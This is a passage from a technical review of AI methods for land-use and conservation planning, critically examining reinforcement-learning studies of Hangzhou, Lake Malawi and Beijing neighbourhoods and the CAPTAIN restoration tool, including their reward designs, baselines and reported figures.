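- **Error estimates.** The surrogate gives a single number for each change. The project's software already includes a method for estimating how uncertain that number is, but the study did not use it.
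- **Readable rules.** Evolution can produce a list of if-then rules in place of a neural network, which would let a planner see why a cell gets its recommendation.
- **Better costs and more objectives.** The cost of each type of conversion could vary by region, and the search could also take account of water use, nitrate pollution and food production.
- **Plans over several years.** A rule could recommend changes for the next five years in order to reach a target.

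Regional costs would probably improve the system most, because they would replace the weakest proxy. Error estimates would be the easiest to add, and the search could use them to avoid plans whose carbon savings are very uncertain. The list does not include running the evolved plans through BLUE or measuring how unevenly they spread the land changes. Cognizant says the next step is to work with planners and other stakeholders. Meanwhile, the team has applied its method to En-ROADS, an online climate simulator.

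## Lake Malawi and Hangzhou: reinforcement learning that reallocates land cell by cell

Project Resilience scores each cell of the map separately, so a new forest counts the same whether it adjoins another forest or stands alone among fields. On real land, the effect of a change also depends on what is nearby. Animals need connected habitat, families need schools they can reach, and crops at the water's edge pollute a lake more than crops further inland. Several researchers have therefore used RL to change the land type of one cell at a time, scoring the whole map after each change. The two studies below, of central Hangzhou in eastern China and the shore of Lake Malawi, report results from simulation only, and neither describes any use by a planning authority.

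### City neighbourhoods and eight human planners

Both studies cite *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which used PPO to train an agent to place schools, hospitals, shops, offices and parks in city neighbourhoods. City blocks have irregular shapes, so the team used a network of plots, road segments and junctions instead of a grid. Fixed rules determine the order in which facilities are placed and the shape of each plot, so the agent only chooses locations, but a plan can take 100 placements with thousands of possible locations for each.

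The agent receives its reward when the land-use plan is complete:

reward = α × service + ecology

Service measures how many kinds of facility residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. Ecology measures the coverage of parks and green space, and α is the weight on service.

The researchers kept the roads and housing of two existing neighbourhoods in Beijing, each about 4 km², and let the agent plan the rest. Eight professional planners received the same starting map and requirements. The agent scored higher than all eight on both measures in both neighbourhoods. In Dahongmen, it beat the best planner by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. After about two days of training, the agent could produce a plan in less than a second, while the planners needed 50 to 100 minutes.

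The agent had trained on about a million plans to maximise exactly these two measures, so it should win on them. In a more informative second test, Zheng and colleagues asked 100 designers to choose between a human plan and an AI plan in each of ten pairs, without saying which was which. The designers had no clear preference in most pairs. The AI won two pairs easily, with 76 and 85 of the 100 votes, both in the other neighbourhood, Huilongguan. In Dahongmen the votes were close to even in all five pairs. Professionals therefore found the AI's plans at least respectable, but its lead on the two measures did not make them prefer its plans in Dahongmen.

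In most of the experiments, the team also left out what they describe as hundreds of planning rules, along with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They argue that the program could enforce such rules by blocking certain actions. This would work for a rule that a school plot must be wide enough for a playground, but it is harder to see how it would account for whether an owner agrees to sell. Tsinghua University quotes Paolo Santi of the MIT Senseable City Lab, who wrote that the work demonstrates feasibility and "leaves many avenues open for future research".

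Existing neighbourhoods are an easier baseline to beat. *Intelli-Planner* (2026), which combines RL with a language model, reports scores 27% to 45% above the original human designs in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. It notes that experts drew up those designs decades ago and may have had other goals. Its lead over competing computer methods is much smaller, between 1.6% and 5.4%. Most of the improvement over the old plans may therefore come from optimising for the new score, whichever method is used.

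### Hangzhou: carbon from buildings and travel

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Urban Land-Use Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, focused on carbon rather than accessibility. They divided central Hangzhou into a grid of 42 by 32 cells, each about 500 metres wide, and trained a PPO agent on blocks of 10 by 10 cells. They used online maps to count the homes, companies, schools, restaurants, shops, scenic spots, factories and clinics in each cell. In each action, the agent selects a cell and raises or lowers its amounts of these eight uses.

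The simulator estimates emissions from buildings and travel. For buildings, it multiplies the area under each use by a fixed factor, in kilograms of CO2 per square metre per year. Housing has a factor of 28.5, offices 48.2 and medical buildings 63.6, while parks have −0.82 because plants absorb carbon. For travel, it estimates the probability that people will use each mode of transport between two cells, then multiplies it by the distance and the mode's emissions per kilometre. In the paper's example, a 2 km trip has a 70% chance of being by car, which emits 0.2 units per km, and a 30% chance of being by metro, which emits 0.05. The expected emissions are 0.7 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.31.

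Shorter trips emit less, so the agent places homes, restaurants and shops close together. This agrees with earlier research on compact cities. However, almost nothing limits the concentration. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no constraints for the cost of buying land, the displacement of residents and businesses, political feasibility or fairness.

The paper lists the agent's ten actions in one test run, and seven of them change the same cell. That cell goes from 29 residential entries to 58, from 106 restaurants to 212, and from 4 scenic spots to none. The reward does little to protect parks, because a square metre of park absorbs less than 3% of what a square metre of housing emits, and the reward includes no other benefit of a park.

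This cell gains far more homes than the three other cells edited by the agent in this run lose, and the paper doesn't mention a rule that keeps the city's total fixed. Without such a rule, the before and after maps may describe cities with different numbers of homes and shops. A planner needs to know how to house the same population with lower emissions, which requires the total to stay constant.

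### What the 15% is measured against

The abstract claims carbon reductions of "up to 15%" compared with baseline configurations. This figure compares the simulator's emissions estimate for the agent's layout with its estimate for the test area's present layout. The baseline is neither a measurement of Hangzhou's emissions nor a forecast of how the city would grow under current plans.

The size of the reduction is also hard to establish. In the results, 15.2% is the average over 50 test runs rather than the maximum, and the best run reaches 18.7%. A genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, averages 6.8%. But the one run the paper describes in detail lowers emissions by only 1.84%. According to the paper, a run also ends once emissions fall below 95% of their initial level. Under that rule, a run could reach a 15% reduction only if its last action, a change to one cell out of a hundred,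 removed at least another 10% of the original total. The team's earlier study, *Urban travel carbon emission mitigation approach using deep reinforcement learning* (2024), reported reductions of 0.47% and 0.61%.

The discrepancy may come from the scale used to measure emissions. During training, the program converts emissions to a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest level observed and 1 the highest. If the lowest level is 90 units, the highest is 110 and the present layout emits 100, the present layout scores 0.5. Cutting its emissions by 1.84% lowers the score to 0.408, a fall of 18.4%. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't specify whether its 15% comes from such a scale. Without an explanation of the discrepancy, the 15% isn't a reliable estimate even of what happens in the simulator.

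### The map of Lake Malawi and the agent's moves

*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, a preprint by Ying Yao of the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites the Hangzhou study and adapts its grid to a rural area. The study covers a 25 by 25 km square on the western shore, a small part of the basin. Water covers 45.2% of the square, crops 24.5%, rangeland 19.7%, buildings 7.9% and wetlands 2.4%. Trees cover only 0.3%, or about 190 hectares.

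Yao divides the square into 50 by 50 cells of 25 hectares each, and the agent works on blocks of 10 by 10 cells. It can reallocate land among trees, crops, built land, bare ground and rangeland, but water and wetlands stay fixed. Each action converts up to 5 hectares in one cell from one type to another, and an episode has up to 500 actions.

With 100 cells, five types to take from and five to add to, the agent has 2,500 possible actions. Many make no sense, such as removing trees from a cell that has none. Yao therefore uses action masking. Before each step, the program checks every action and sets the probability of each forbidden one to zero, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error to avoid them.

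The mask also enforces one environmental rule. The agent may not add crops or buildings in cells next to water, however much they would raise the score. This hard constraint applies only to new development. Existing fields and houses on the shore may stay, or the agent may replace them with trees.

### The reward and its five weights

The reward for each action is the change in the total value of the map:

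reward = V(after) − V(before), where V = V_eco + V_spatial

V_eco is the ecosystem service value, the estimated monetary value of what each hectare provides to people every year. The program rescales the value of each land type to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that type's share of each cell, and adds the results. V_spatial is a weighted sum of five terms that depend on where the land types are.

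| Spatial term | Weight | What changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree contiguity | 1 | Bonus for trees in adjoining cells |
| Crop contiguity | 4 | Bonus for crops in adjoining cells |
| Built contiguity | 2 | Bonus for buildings in adjoining cells |
| Water buffer | 6 | Penalty for crops and buildings beside water |
| Shoreline trees | 5 | Bonus for trees beside water |

The weight on the water buffer starts at 1 and rises to 6 over the first 60% of training, so the agent can learn to make profitable changes before the penalty becomes severe.

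To calculate a contiguity bonus, the program takes each cell's share of a land type and multiplies it by the total share of that type in the four adjacent cells. It adds up these products over the block and applies a logarithm:

C = ln(1 + sum of products)

Suppose a block has just two cells of crops, each completely covered. If the two cells touch, each contributes 1 × 1, so C is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they are apart, C is zero. C has a weight of 4, so putting the cells together adds 4.4. Turning a whole cell of rangeland into crops adds only 0.13 to V_eco, even at the highest crop value that Yao uses, so the first pair of adjoining fields adds as much as converting 34 cells. The logarithm makes later bonuses smaller. If the sum of products is already 100, a further 2 adds only about 0.08 after weighting.

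Yao justifies the contiguity terms partly by habitat connectivity, yet crops have four times the weight of trees. Yao doesn't explain this choice in the preprint, and a lakeside council might well have reversed the two weights.

### How the values per hectare decide the plan

The table gives the annual value of a hectare of each land type and the gain in V_eco, in dollars, from replacing 5 hectares of rangeland with that type.

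| Land type | Value per hectare | Gain on 5 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, with the uplift | $332 | $740 |
| Built land | $295 | $555 |
| Crops, without the uplift | $246 | $310 |
| Trees | $238 | $270 |
| Rangeland | $184 | $0 |

The uplift raises the value of crops by 35%, from $246 to $332. Yao applies it on the assumption that farmers use regenerative agriculture, which is meant to restore soil and retain water.

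Without the uplift, built land is the most valuable type that the agent can create. Paving over a hectare of forest raises the ecosystem service value by $57 a year. Yao trained three versions of the agent, and the results follow these numbers closely:

- **Ecosystem value only.** With no spatial terms, the agent spreads built land aggressively. Yao calls the result "ecologically unrealistic", even though the rule against new building beside water still applies.
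- **Spatial terms, without the uplift.** The agent clusters built land, consolidates forest and plants trees along the shore. It makes a mixture of conversions, and cropland remains moderate.
- **Spatial terms and the uplift.** This is the main version. Built land stays clustered and more restrained, and crops expand at the expense of rangeland and bare ground.

Bare ground covers only 0.1% of the area, so most of the new cropland must come from rangeland. Yao rates the "ecological realism" of the last two versions as high, but this is a personal judgement of the maps, made without a field check or a panel of ecologists.

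The second version still values built land more than trees, the imbalance that caused the sprawl. The spatial terms prevent sprawl by giving the agent a higher reward for putting built land in compact blocks away from the water. If a planner lowered the contiguity weights, the sprawl could return.

The third version depends heavily on the uplift. Built land is worth 1.2 times as much as ordinary crops, so crops overtake it only if the uplift is above 20%. At 15%, built land would still have the highest value per hectare, though the large bonus for adjoining crops could change the plan. The uplift also accounts for $86 of the $148 gain from turning a hectare of rangeland into crops. The model applies the uplift to all new cropland and leaves out the cost of training farmers or changing equipment, as well as the possibility that farmers won't adopt the methods.

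### Where the values come from

Researchers rarely have the time or money to estimate ecosystem service values for every site, so they can use benefit transfer, which applies values from sites already studied to other sites. Yao takes the ratios between the values of different land types from global averages based on more than 300 case studies. To fit local conditions, Yao scales these ratios to a figure of $554 per hectare per year from a master's thesis on the Lake Chiuta wetland in southern Malawi.

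The local figure of $554 has no effect on the plan, because the program divides every value by the highest one, the $1,136 for wetlands, before it calculates the reward. If the thesis had arrived at twice as much, all the values would double and the division would cancel the change. The preprint also assigns the $554 to open water, although the thesis valued a wetland, but this makes no difference for the same reason. The agent's choices depend entirely on the global ratios and the crop uplift, so the Malawian valuation data serve only to express the result in plausible dollars.

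Global ratios may not suit this shore. Even within the Zambezi basin, which includes Lake Malawi, estimates of a household's yearly net income from livestock range from $31 in one wetland to $422 in another. A ratio that values rangeland at 75% of ordinary cropland could be far too low where herding is profitable, or too high where it isn't. Benefit transfer also uses averages, while a plan changes particular hectares. The first grove of trees in a treeless district may be worth much more than an average hectare of forest. The preprint also doesn't explain the assumption behind the sprawl, that a hectare of buildings provides more ecosystem services than a hectare of trees.

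The uplift that turned the plan from buildings to crops has no traceable evidence behind it. Yao attributes the number to an estimate from the "new water paradigm" and cites a text by B. W. Mueller, apparently Mueller (2016), an essay in *The New Water Paradigm* that advocates collecting rainwater and restoring vegetation to repair local water cycles. The 2016 text has no estimate of crop yields or land values, and no figure of 1.35 or 35%. The number may have come from another version or another calculation, but the preprint doesn't show one.

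The reward has no separate terms for carbon or species. The ecosystem values may include some of the carbon benefit, but the study doesn't report how much carbon the plan would store or release. Yao's introduction stresses that the lake has more than 1,000 fish species found nowhere else, and the two shoreline terms are the only proxy for their protection. These terms count only land directly beside water, so fertiliser from a new field two cells inland could wash into the lake without the model recording any harm.

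### A water limit that no plan can reach

Yao includes a safeguard for the water cycle. An episode is supposed to end if a block's total evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soil return to the air, falls too far. In satellite data for the study area, evapotranspiration averages 934 kg per square metre a year for trees, 746 for rangeland, 676 for crops, 649 for built land and 592 for bare ground.

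The setting allows total evapotranspiration to fall by up to 100%. Even if the agent turned a block of pure forest entirely into bare ground, evapotranspiration would fall by only 37%, so the limit has no effect on any result in the preprint.

A lower limit could have mattered. Converting rangeland to crops reduces evapotranspiration by about 9%, and converting it to built land reduces it by 13%. With a 5% limit, the agent could have converted only about half of an all-rangeland block to crops before the episode ended. The main plan expands this kind of conversion, so a limit low enough to constrain the agent would have tested whether the proposed cropland was compatible with the author's concern for water.

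### A one-step method beat PPO on every test

Yao compared the trained agent with two simple methods that used the same actions, mask and score. One chose permitted actions at random. The other, a greedy method, tried every permitted action in the simulator, took the one that raised the score most, and repeated. It looked only one step ahead and required no training.

On average over 24 test blocks, the random method lowered the score by 4.82, PPO raised it by 8.50, and the greedy method raised it by 12.95. PPO improved every block, but the greedy method improved each one more. The preprint describes these gains as increases in total ecosystem service value, but the score also includes the five spatial terms, so the gains can't be converted into dollars.

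The 24 test blocks are less varied than 24 separate blocks would be. Yao enlarged the test set by shifting each original block by up to two cells, which produced 48 overlapping blocks, and then removed half because they were mostly water or wetland. Because of these shifts, some training blocks may include cells from neighbouring test blocks. That would help PPO, if anything, but PPO still lost every comparison.

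The preprint reports the average of each part of the score at the end of the episodes. Multiplying the differences in these averages by each part's weight shows which parts PPO did worse on.

| Part of the score | Weight | PPO | Greedy | Greedy's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem value | 1 | 27.59 | 27.66 | 0.07 |
| Water buffer penalty | −6 | 0.357 | 0.000 | 2.14 |
| Shoreline trees | 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
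| Crop contiguity | 4 | 5.23 | 5.45 | 0.88 |
| Built contiguity | 2 | 3.89 | 4.20 | 0.62 |
| Tree contiguity | 1 | 2.30 | 2.08 | −0.22 |

The advantages add up to 4.49, which matches the overall gap of 4.45 apart from rounding. The two methods were almost equal on ecosystem value, and about 70% of the gap comes from the two shoreline terms.

This supports the first of Yao's three explanations, that the agent has too little information about water. The agent's input contains only the five land types it can change. If their shares of a cell add up to less than 100%, part of the cell is off limits, but the input doesn't show whether that part is lake or wetland. Yet the score depends on which cells adjoin the lake. The greedy method doesn't have this problem because it calculates the effect on the score before choosing. Adding a map of the water to the agent's input would be an easy fix and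 would show how much of the gap the missing information explains.

Yao's second explanation is that training stopped too early, since the agent's choices were still quite random at the end. The third is that 2,500 actions are too many for the agent to explore well. To tell the explanations apart, Yao proposes training a network to imitate the greedy method and then continuing with PPO. If the result matches or beats the greedy method, the original problem was in the training; otherwise, the agent's input or the reward needs work.

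### Whether this problem needs reinforcement learning

PPO did not match the greedy method on any test, even though RL can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. That ability could help because, for example, a first isolated patch of forest earns no contiguity bonus until a second patch joins it. A greedy method can miss such combinations, and nobody has shown that the greedy plans for Lake Malawi are the best possible.

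The problem also lacks most of what makes decisions over time difficult. No years pass between actions, no trees grow, and the outcome of every action is certain. Each reward is the change in total value, so the rewards add up to the difference in value between the final map and the first one, however the agent got there (apart from the changing weight on the water buffer during training). In effect, Yao uses a method for sequences to solve a problem about a single map. The discount factor of 0.99 distorts the sum of rewards, because an improvement at step 300 counts only 5% as much as the same improvement at the first step, although both would appear in the same finished plan.

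Speed could still be a reason to use RL. The greedy method may have to score up to 2,000 permitted actions at each of 500 steps, or a million maps for one block. After 1.5 million training steps, PPO can plan a new block with 500 quick decisions. This speed could matter for a whole country, or for a tool that updates a plan while a user changes the priorities. It hardly matters for a square 25 km wide, since each score takes only simple arithmetic on a small grid. Yao also tested the agent only in this area, so there is no evidence that it could plan another shore without new training.

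The case for RL is stronger in the neighbourhoods that Zheng and colleagues planned. The agent receives a score only for a complete plan, and each facility changes the shape of the land left for the next one, so a one-step method has much less information to guide each choice. Their agent also beat a genetic algorithm on every measure. In Hangzhou the agent is rewarded at every step, as at Lake Malawi, but it was not compared with a greedy method. Without that comparison, its higher score than a genetic algorithm is weak evidence for RL, because the genetic algorithm had to search afresh for each block and the paper doesn't report how many plans it could try.

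Yao lists comparisons with established optimisation methods as future work. *CityPlanner* (2026) runs three search heuristics and three PPO methods on the same land-allocation tasks, a design that would suit such a test. One heuristic, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse plan to escape a dead end. Running it on the Lake Malawi score would require no training and would show whether looking beyond the next step brings any benefit there.

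## CAPTAIN: choosing where to protect and restore for carbon, species and cost

Unlike Project Resilience and the Lake Malawi study, CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence) counts species. It simulates the populations of hundreds of species on a grid and trains a decision rule to choose which cells to protect or restore. The simulated populations grow, spread or die out between one choice and the next. All the results below come from simulations, although three of the studies use real species data. None of the studies describes a government or landowner acting on a CAPTAIN plan.

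### The 2022 version and Marxan

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN, a tool for choosing protected areas on a limited budget. In its simulation, logging and other disturbance increase over time, and the climate warms. At each step, the agent can buy one block of 5 by 5 cells, which reduces disturbance there to a low level. In the main version, the reward depends on how many species survive.

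Across 250 simulations, CAPTAIN protected 26% more species than random choice when it had a full survey of the species at every step. The gain was 24.9% with regular surveys that recorded only whether a species was present and included the kind of errors volunteers make, compared with 20% with a single perfect survey at the start.

The team also trained a version to protect as many cells as possible. It chose the cheapest ones and protected 27.6% more cells than random choice, but lost 13.6% more species. Nearly 200 countries have committed to protecting 30% of land and sea by 2030, but this result suggests that area alone is a poor proxy for species survival.

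The standard software for this kind of planning is Marxan. The user sets a target for each species, such as protecting 10% of its range, and Marxan uses simulated annealing to search for the lowest-cost set of sites that meets all the targets. It scores each plan by adding the cost of the sites to a penalty for any missed target, as *Multi-scale multi-level marine spatial planning* explains. *Incorporation of human–wildlife interactions in ecosystem‐based management to enhance conservation*, for example, used Marxan to find sites that would cover 30% or 50% of the habitat of endangered guitarfish.

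Silvestro and colleagues compared the two programs in the same 250 simulations. When both chose all their sites at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of the simulations, and its losses were 9.2% lower on average. When both chose one site per step, CAPTAIN did better in 77.2% of the simulations, with losses 18.5% lower.

The researchers then used real data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The budget covered protection of at most 10% of the island, and the target was to protect 10% of each species' range. They repeated the test 50 times with different assumptions about where disturbance had already wiped out a species. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the repeats, and Marxan did so in at most 2%. The median share of a species' range under protection was 22% with CAPTAIN and 14% with Marxan.

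These results probably overstate CAPTAIN's advantage. A plan that protects 9.9% of one tree species' range and at least 10% of the other 1,516 counts as a failure, so Marxan's failures may have been narrow. Marxan's objective also doesn't reward exceeding a target, so a lower median is expected. CAPTAIN's developers had to add a budget limit to Marxan, which normally minimises cost instead. They also chose the settings for both programs, and according to *Development by Design in Colombia*, Marxan is sensitive to several of its settings and depends on experts to review and revise its plans.

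The Madagascar test also has fixed costs, fixed ranges and a yes-or-no choice for each site. Exact methods related to linear programming can handle such problems and would have shown how far each program was from the best possible plan.

### Simulating recovery after restoration

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, extended CAPTAIN from protecting land to restoring it. Their grid has 128 by 128 cells, each about 25 km wide. The coastline, elevation and climate come from a real part of Central and South America, but the species are invented. The agent restores 100 cells in each of 30 steps, for a total of 3,000 cells, or about 30% of the land, to match the United Nations target for restoring degraded ecosystems.

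The program updates the number of individuals of each species in each cell at every step:

N(next) = the smaller of N × (1 − S × δ) × G + I and K

- **N** is the present number of individuals.
- **S** is the species' sensitivity to disturbance, from 0 to 1.
- **δ** is the disturbance in the cell, also from 0 to 1.
- **G** is the growth rate, which is above 1.
- **I** is the number of new individuals that arrive as seeds from other cells, with fewer coming from further away.
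- **K** is the largest number that the cell can support.

Suppose a cell has 50 individuals of a species, with S = 0.5, δ = 0.6, G = 1.2, I = 2 and K = 80. Disturbance kills 30% of them, the survivors multiply by 1.2, and two seedlings arrive, so the next total is 44. If the agent restores the cell instead, δ drops to zero at once, and the population grows from 50 to 62, then to about 76, and then to the limit of 80. A species that has disappeared from a cell can return only if seeds reach it, so the distance between restored cells and surviving populations matters.

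Each individual stores a fixed amount of carbon set by its species. The model doesn't track age, so a seedling counts as much as an old tree of the same species. The researchers acknowledge that carbon may therefore build up faster in the simulation than in a real forest, which makes the 30 steps a poor guide to how many years a restored forest would need.

### A small network ranks the cells

The decision rule is a neural network that takes 16 numbers for each cell, covering its disturbance, the carbon it could regain, its cost, and how many species it has in each class of extinction risk. Five count only species that don't yet live in any restored cell, which helps the agent avoid restoring many cells for the same few species. Others are averages over the surrounding 5 by 5 cells.

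The network has two hidden layers, of three and two nodes, and only about 60 weights. It gives each cell a score, and the agent restores the 100 highest-scoring cells. The agent cannot choose the most expensive 5% of cells, which represent towns and other places that nobody could restore. Silvestro and colleagues trained the network with evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search that shifts the weights towards random variations that earned more reward. A larger network did not perform significantly better.

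They also tried three simple rules, such as choosing the cells with the most threatened species relative to their cost, and these did substantially worse. The restoration study doesn't include a comparison with Marxan.

### How the reward weighs extinction risk

The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

reward = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × species + w₃ × budget

The carbon part is the share of the carbon lost to disturbance that restoration has brought back. The budget part is 1 minus the ratio of the restored cells' cost to a large reference budget, so cheaper plans score higher. The species part depends on the share of each species' population that lives inside restored cells, weighted by the species' extinction risk. The five risk classes take their names from the Red List, the international register of threatened species.

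| Risk class | Weight | Reward for having 30% of a species in restored cells |
|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Near Threatened | 8 | 0.0198 |
| Vulnerable | 16 | 0.0397 |
| Endangered | 32 | 0.0793 |
| Critically Endangered | 64 | 0.1587 |

The weights add up to 121, so the last figure is 0.3 × 64 ÷ 121. The agent gets as much reward for one Critically Endangered species as for 64 species of Least Concern. Many conservation measures give more weight to species at higher risk, but the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Someone who wanted to keep common species common might object to the eightfold jump between the first two classes.

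The paper is also unclear about how it combines species in the same class, because the text describes an average but the printed formula is a sum. An average would keep the species part at or below 1, like the carbon part, but a sum could reach about 35 in a training simulation of 250 species, if they had the same mix of risk classes as the test simulations. A small weight on species would then be enough to outweigh carbon. The team has published its code, so other researchers can check which version it used.

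### A little weight on species goes a long way

The team trained five decision rules, which the paper calls Policies 1 to 5. All of them give the budget a weight of 0.5 and divide another 0.5 between carbon and species:

| Decision rule | Carbon weight | Species weight |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mostly carbon | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly species | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Species only | 0 | 0.5 |

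In 100 test simulations with 500 species each, the carbon-only rule raised stored carbon by 24% on average, and the species-only rule raised it by just over 11%. For rules between these two, the gain declined gradually as the weight on carbon fell.

The results for species, by contrast, changed suddenly. With the carbon-only rule, 30% of species moved to a lower risk class, compared with 71% to 76% under each of the other four rules, including the one that gave species a weight of only 0.1. The number of threatened species (those in the top three risk classes) fell by about 25% with the carbon-only rule and by 62% to 69% with the others. Critically Endangered species were the hardest to help, and their number hardly changed with the carbon-only rule and fell by 27% to 29% with the others.

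Part of this jump probably comes from how the model defines risk. A species drops one risk class once it occupies restored cells covering 10% of its natural range, two at 25%, three at 50% and four at 80%. It can also move up if the total range it occupies shrinks. Since every rule restores 30% of the land, even a random choice of cells would cover about 30% of a typical range. A rule that even partly spreads its cells across different species can therefore get most of them past 10%. On average, 87 of the 500 species start in the lowest class and cannot improve, so the four rules that account for species helped roughly nine out of ten of those that could.

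In a real Red List assessment, assessors would also check whether the population was large enough and still growing. In this model, a restored cell counts even if it contains only one plant. A comparison with random choice would show how much of the improvement depends on the trained network, but the study's three simple rules don't include random choice.

### Carbon and trees in the Atlantic Forest

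The Atlantic Forest of eastern South America is one of the most diverse and threatened forests in the world. Silvestro and colleagues divided it into about 16,000 cells, each 10 km wide, and mapped suitable habitat for about 3,800 species of trees and shrubs. They trained three of the rules further on these data and had each select 4,800 cells, about 30% of the total. The ranges in the table come from 30 runs with different guesses for missing data.

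| Decision rule | Carbon gained (tC/ha) | Species in no restored cell | Species still at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69.3–70.0 | 42–55 | 15–38 |
| Equal | 54.3–58.8 | 3–16 | 0–4 |
| Species only | 30.1–36.9 | 2–8 | 0–1 |

The last column shows how many of the roughly 420 species that start as Endangered or Critically Endangered are still in one of those two classes at the end.

Moving from carbon only to equal weights reduces the carbon by about 18% and brings most of the species that the carbon-only rule misses into restored land. Moving from equal weights to species only reduces the remaining carbon by roughly 40% and protects only a few more species. The equal rule also costs 16% less than the species-only rule and about 1% less than the carbon-only rule. If these estimates are right, a planner would need a strong reason to choose either extreme.

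Only 34.5% of the cells in the carbon-only plan are also in the species-only plan. The carbon-only rule tends to select long, continuous stretches of coast, where the trees can store more carbon, while the species-only rule selects scattered areas because threatened species live in many places.

The habitat maps use real observations of trees, but much of the rest is approximate. The team drew each species' growth rate and sensitivity to disturbance at random, with large trees more sensitive than shrubs, and guessed the extinction risk of species that nobody had assessed. The cost of a cell is the average of its travel time to a town, elevation and crop value, each scaled. Low-lying farmland near a town could therefore get a low cost even if its crops are valuable.

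The plans are fairly stable when only the missing data change. On average, two runs of the same rule share 94% of their cells when the rule considers only carbon, 80% when it uses equal weights and 74% when it considers only species. When the team added random errors to the carbon and cost data, the overlap fell as low as 51%. The broad trade-off is therefore more reliable than the choice of any particular cell, so a landowner can't conclude much from seeing their own land on the map.

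### When a falling population raises the score

The species part of the reward uses this share:

share = individuals inside restored cells ÷ all individuals of the species

Suppose a species has 100 individuals, 30 of them in restored cells, so its share is 0.30. If the population outside those cells then halves from 70 to 35 and the population inside stays the same, the share rises to 30 ÷ 65, or 0.46. For a Critically Endangered species, the reward rises from 0.159 to 0.244 even though the species has lost 35 individuals. If the outside population disappears, the share reaches its maximum of 1.

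Conversely, the agent loses reward when restoration helps the surrounding area. If seeds from restored land raise the outside population from 70 to 120, the share falls to 0.20.

This flaw probably had little effect on the study's results. Disturbance outside the restored cells stays constant, and the agent can only restore land, so it cannot deliberately harm a population. But CAPTAIN also allows disturbance and climate to change over time, and then the score could improve while a species collapsed everywhere outside the restored cells.

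Dividing by a fixed number would solve the problem. If the species would have 200 individuals under natural conditions, 30 individuals inside restored cells would score 0.15 whatever happened outside. The carbon part of the reward already uses a fixed baseline.

A second problem is that the risk weights depend on a species' current class. A Critically Endangered species with 30% of its population in restored cells adds 0.159 to the reward. If those cells also cover 30% of its natural range, the species moves two classes to Vulnerable and adds only 0.040, so the agent loses three quarters of its reward for that species by helping it recover. The formula compensates only when a class is empty, by adding the full amount for that class, which is 0.53 for Critically Endangered. The reward can therefore fall as the first species recover and jump when the last one leaves the class. The trained rules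 still moved many species to safer classes, so the problem did not prevent learning, but a reward that rose with each recovery would be easier to learn from and to explain.

### Displaced farming does not reappear

When the agent restores a cell, the disturbance there drops to zero and none of it moves elsewhere. In the simulation, a farmer who loses a field does not clear another one, and a logging company does not move to the next valley. The budget part of the reward can include the lost harvest as a cost, but the simulation treats the demand for food and timber as if it had disappeared, so it cannot show leakage.

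Suppose the agent restores a cell with a disturbance of 0.7, and half of that disturbance moves to a neighbouring cell, raising its disturbance from 0.2 to 0.55. For a species with a sensitivity of 0.8, disturbance would then kill 44% of individuals in the neighbouring cell at each step, up from 16%. The model leaves out this loss.

Adding displacement to the model without changing the species measure could increase the agent's reward for plans that push farming into other habitat, because the population outside would shrink and the share inside would rise. The reported risk classes would reflect some of the damage, because a species moves up a class when its occupied range falls below 80% of its starting size. But if the population halved in every outside cell without disappearing from any, its range and class would stay the same.

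### Paying for species as well as carbon

Many restoration projects pay their costs by selling carbon credits, each for one tonne captured. A tonne counts the same wherever it is stored, so buyers look for low prices and projects go to cheap, degraded land, even if few rare species would benefit. Silvestro and colleagues propose bundling these credits with biodiversity credits from the same site. Biodiversity credits have no agreed unit. In Colombia, one credit is a hectare, regardless of how many species benefit. The researchers instead award one credit for each species that moves from a threatened class to a non-threatened one.

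An invented example shows how to work out the price of a species credit. Two projects each cost $100 million. The first, planned only for carbon, sells $100 million of carbon credits and moves 10 species out of the threatened classes. The second sells $90 million of carbon credits and moves 30 species. With carbon credits alone, the second project loses $10 million. If a species credit sells for $500,000, both projects earn $105 million in total. At any higher price, the second project is the better investment.

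In the simulations, the team set the value of carbon so that the carbon-only rule broke even. With no payment for species, the mostly-carbon rule lost about 10% and the species-only rule about 50%. When a species credit was worth the same as one unit of carbon credit, the mostly-carbon rule made a profit of more than 10%. The other three rules matched the carbon-only rule when a species credit was worth 2.6 to 3.5 units of carbon credit. The paper gives two matching prices for the mostly-carbon rule, 0.8 in one sentence and 1.2 in the next.

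These prices have no meaning outside the simulation. Its unit of carbon is arbitrary, so a price of 0.8 doesn't mean that a species is worth less than a tonne of carbon. The prices also depend on the region. When the team tried the rules in 100 other places, all of them became profitable only at the highest price tested, four units per species.

The credit also favors different species from the reward. A Vulnerable species leaves the threatened classes once it occupies restored cells covering 10% of its range, while an Endangered species needs 25% and a Critically Endangered one needs 50%. Each earns one credit, so a company trying to sell the most credits would usually concentrate on Vulnerable species. Paying more for species at higher initial risk would reduce this problem, but it would give sellers a reason to exaggerate that risk.

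Four of the restoration study's eight authors, including Silvestro, declare that they co-founded Captain Technologies, a company in London. The same four wrote the 2022 paper and declared no competing interests in it. The company could presumably benefit if governments or sellers of credits adopted the software. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason for researchers with no stake in either program to compare CAPTAIN with Marxan.

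### New Zealand's sea floor: smaller steps work better

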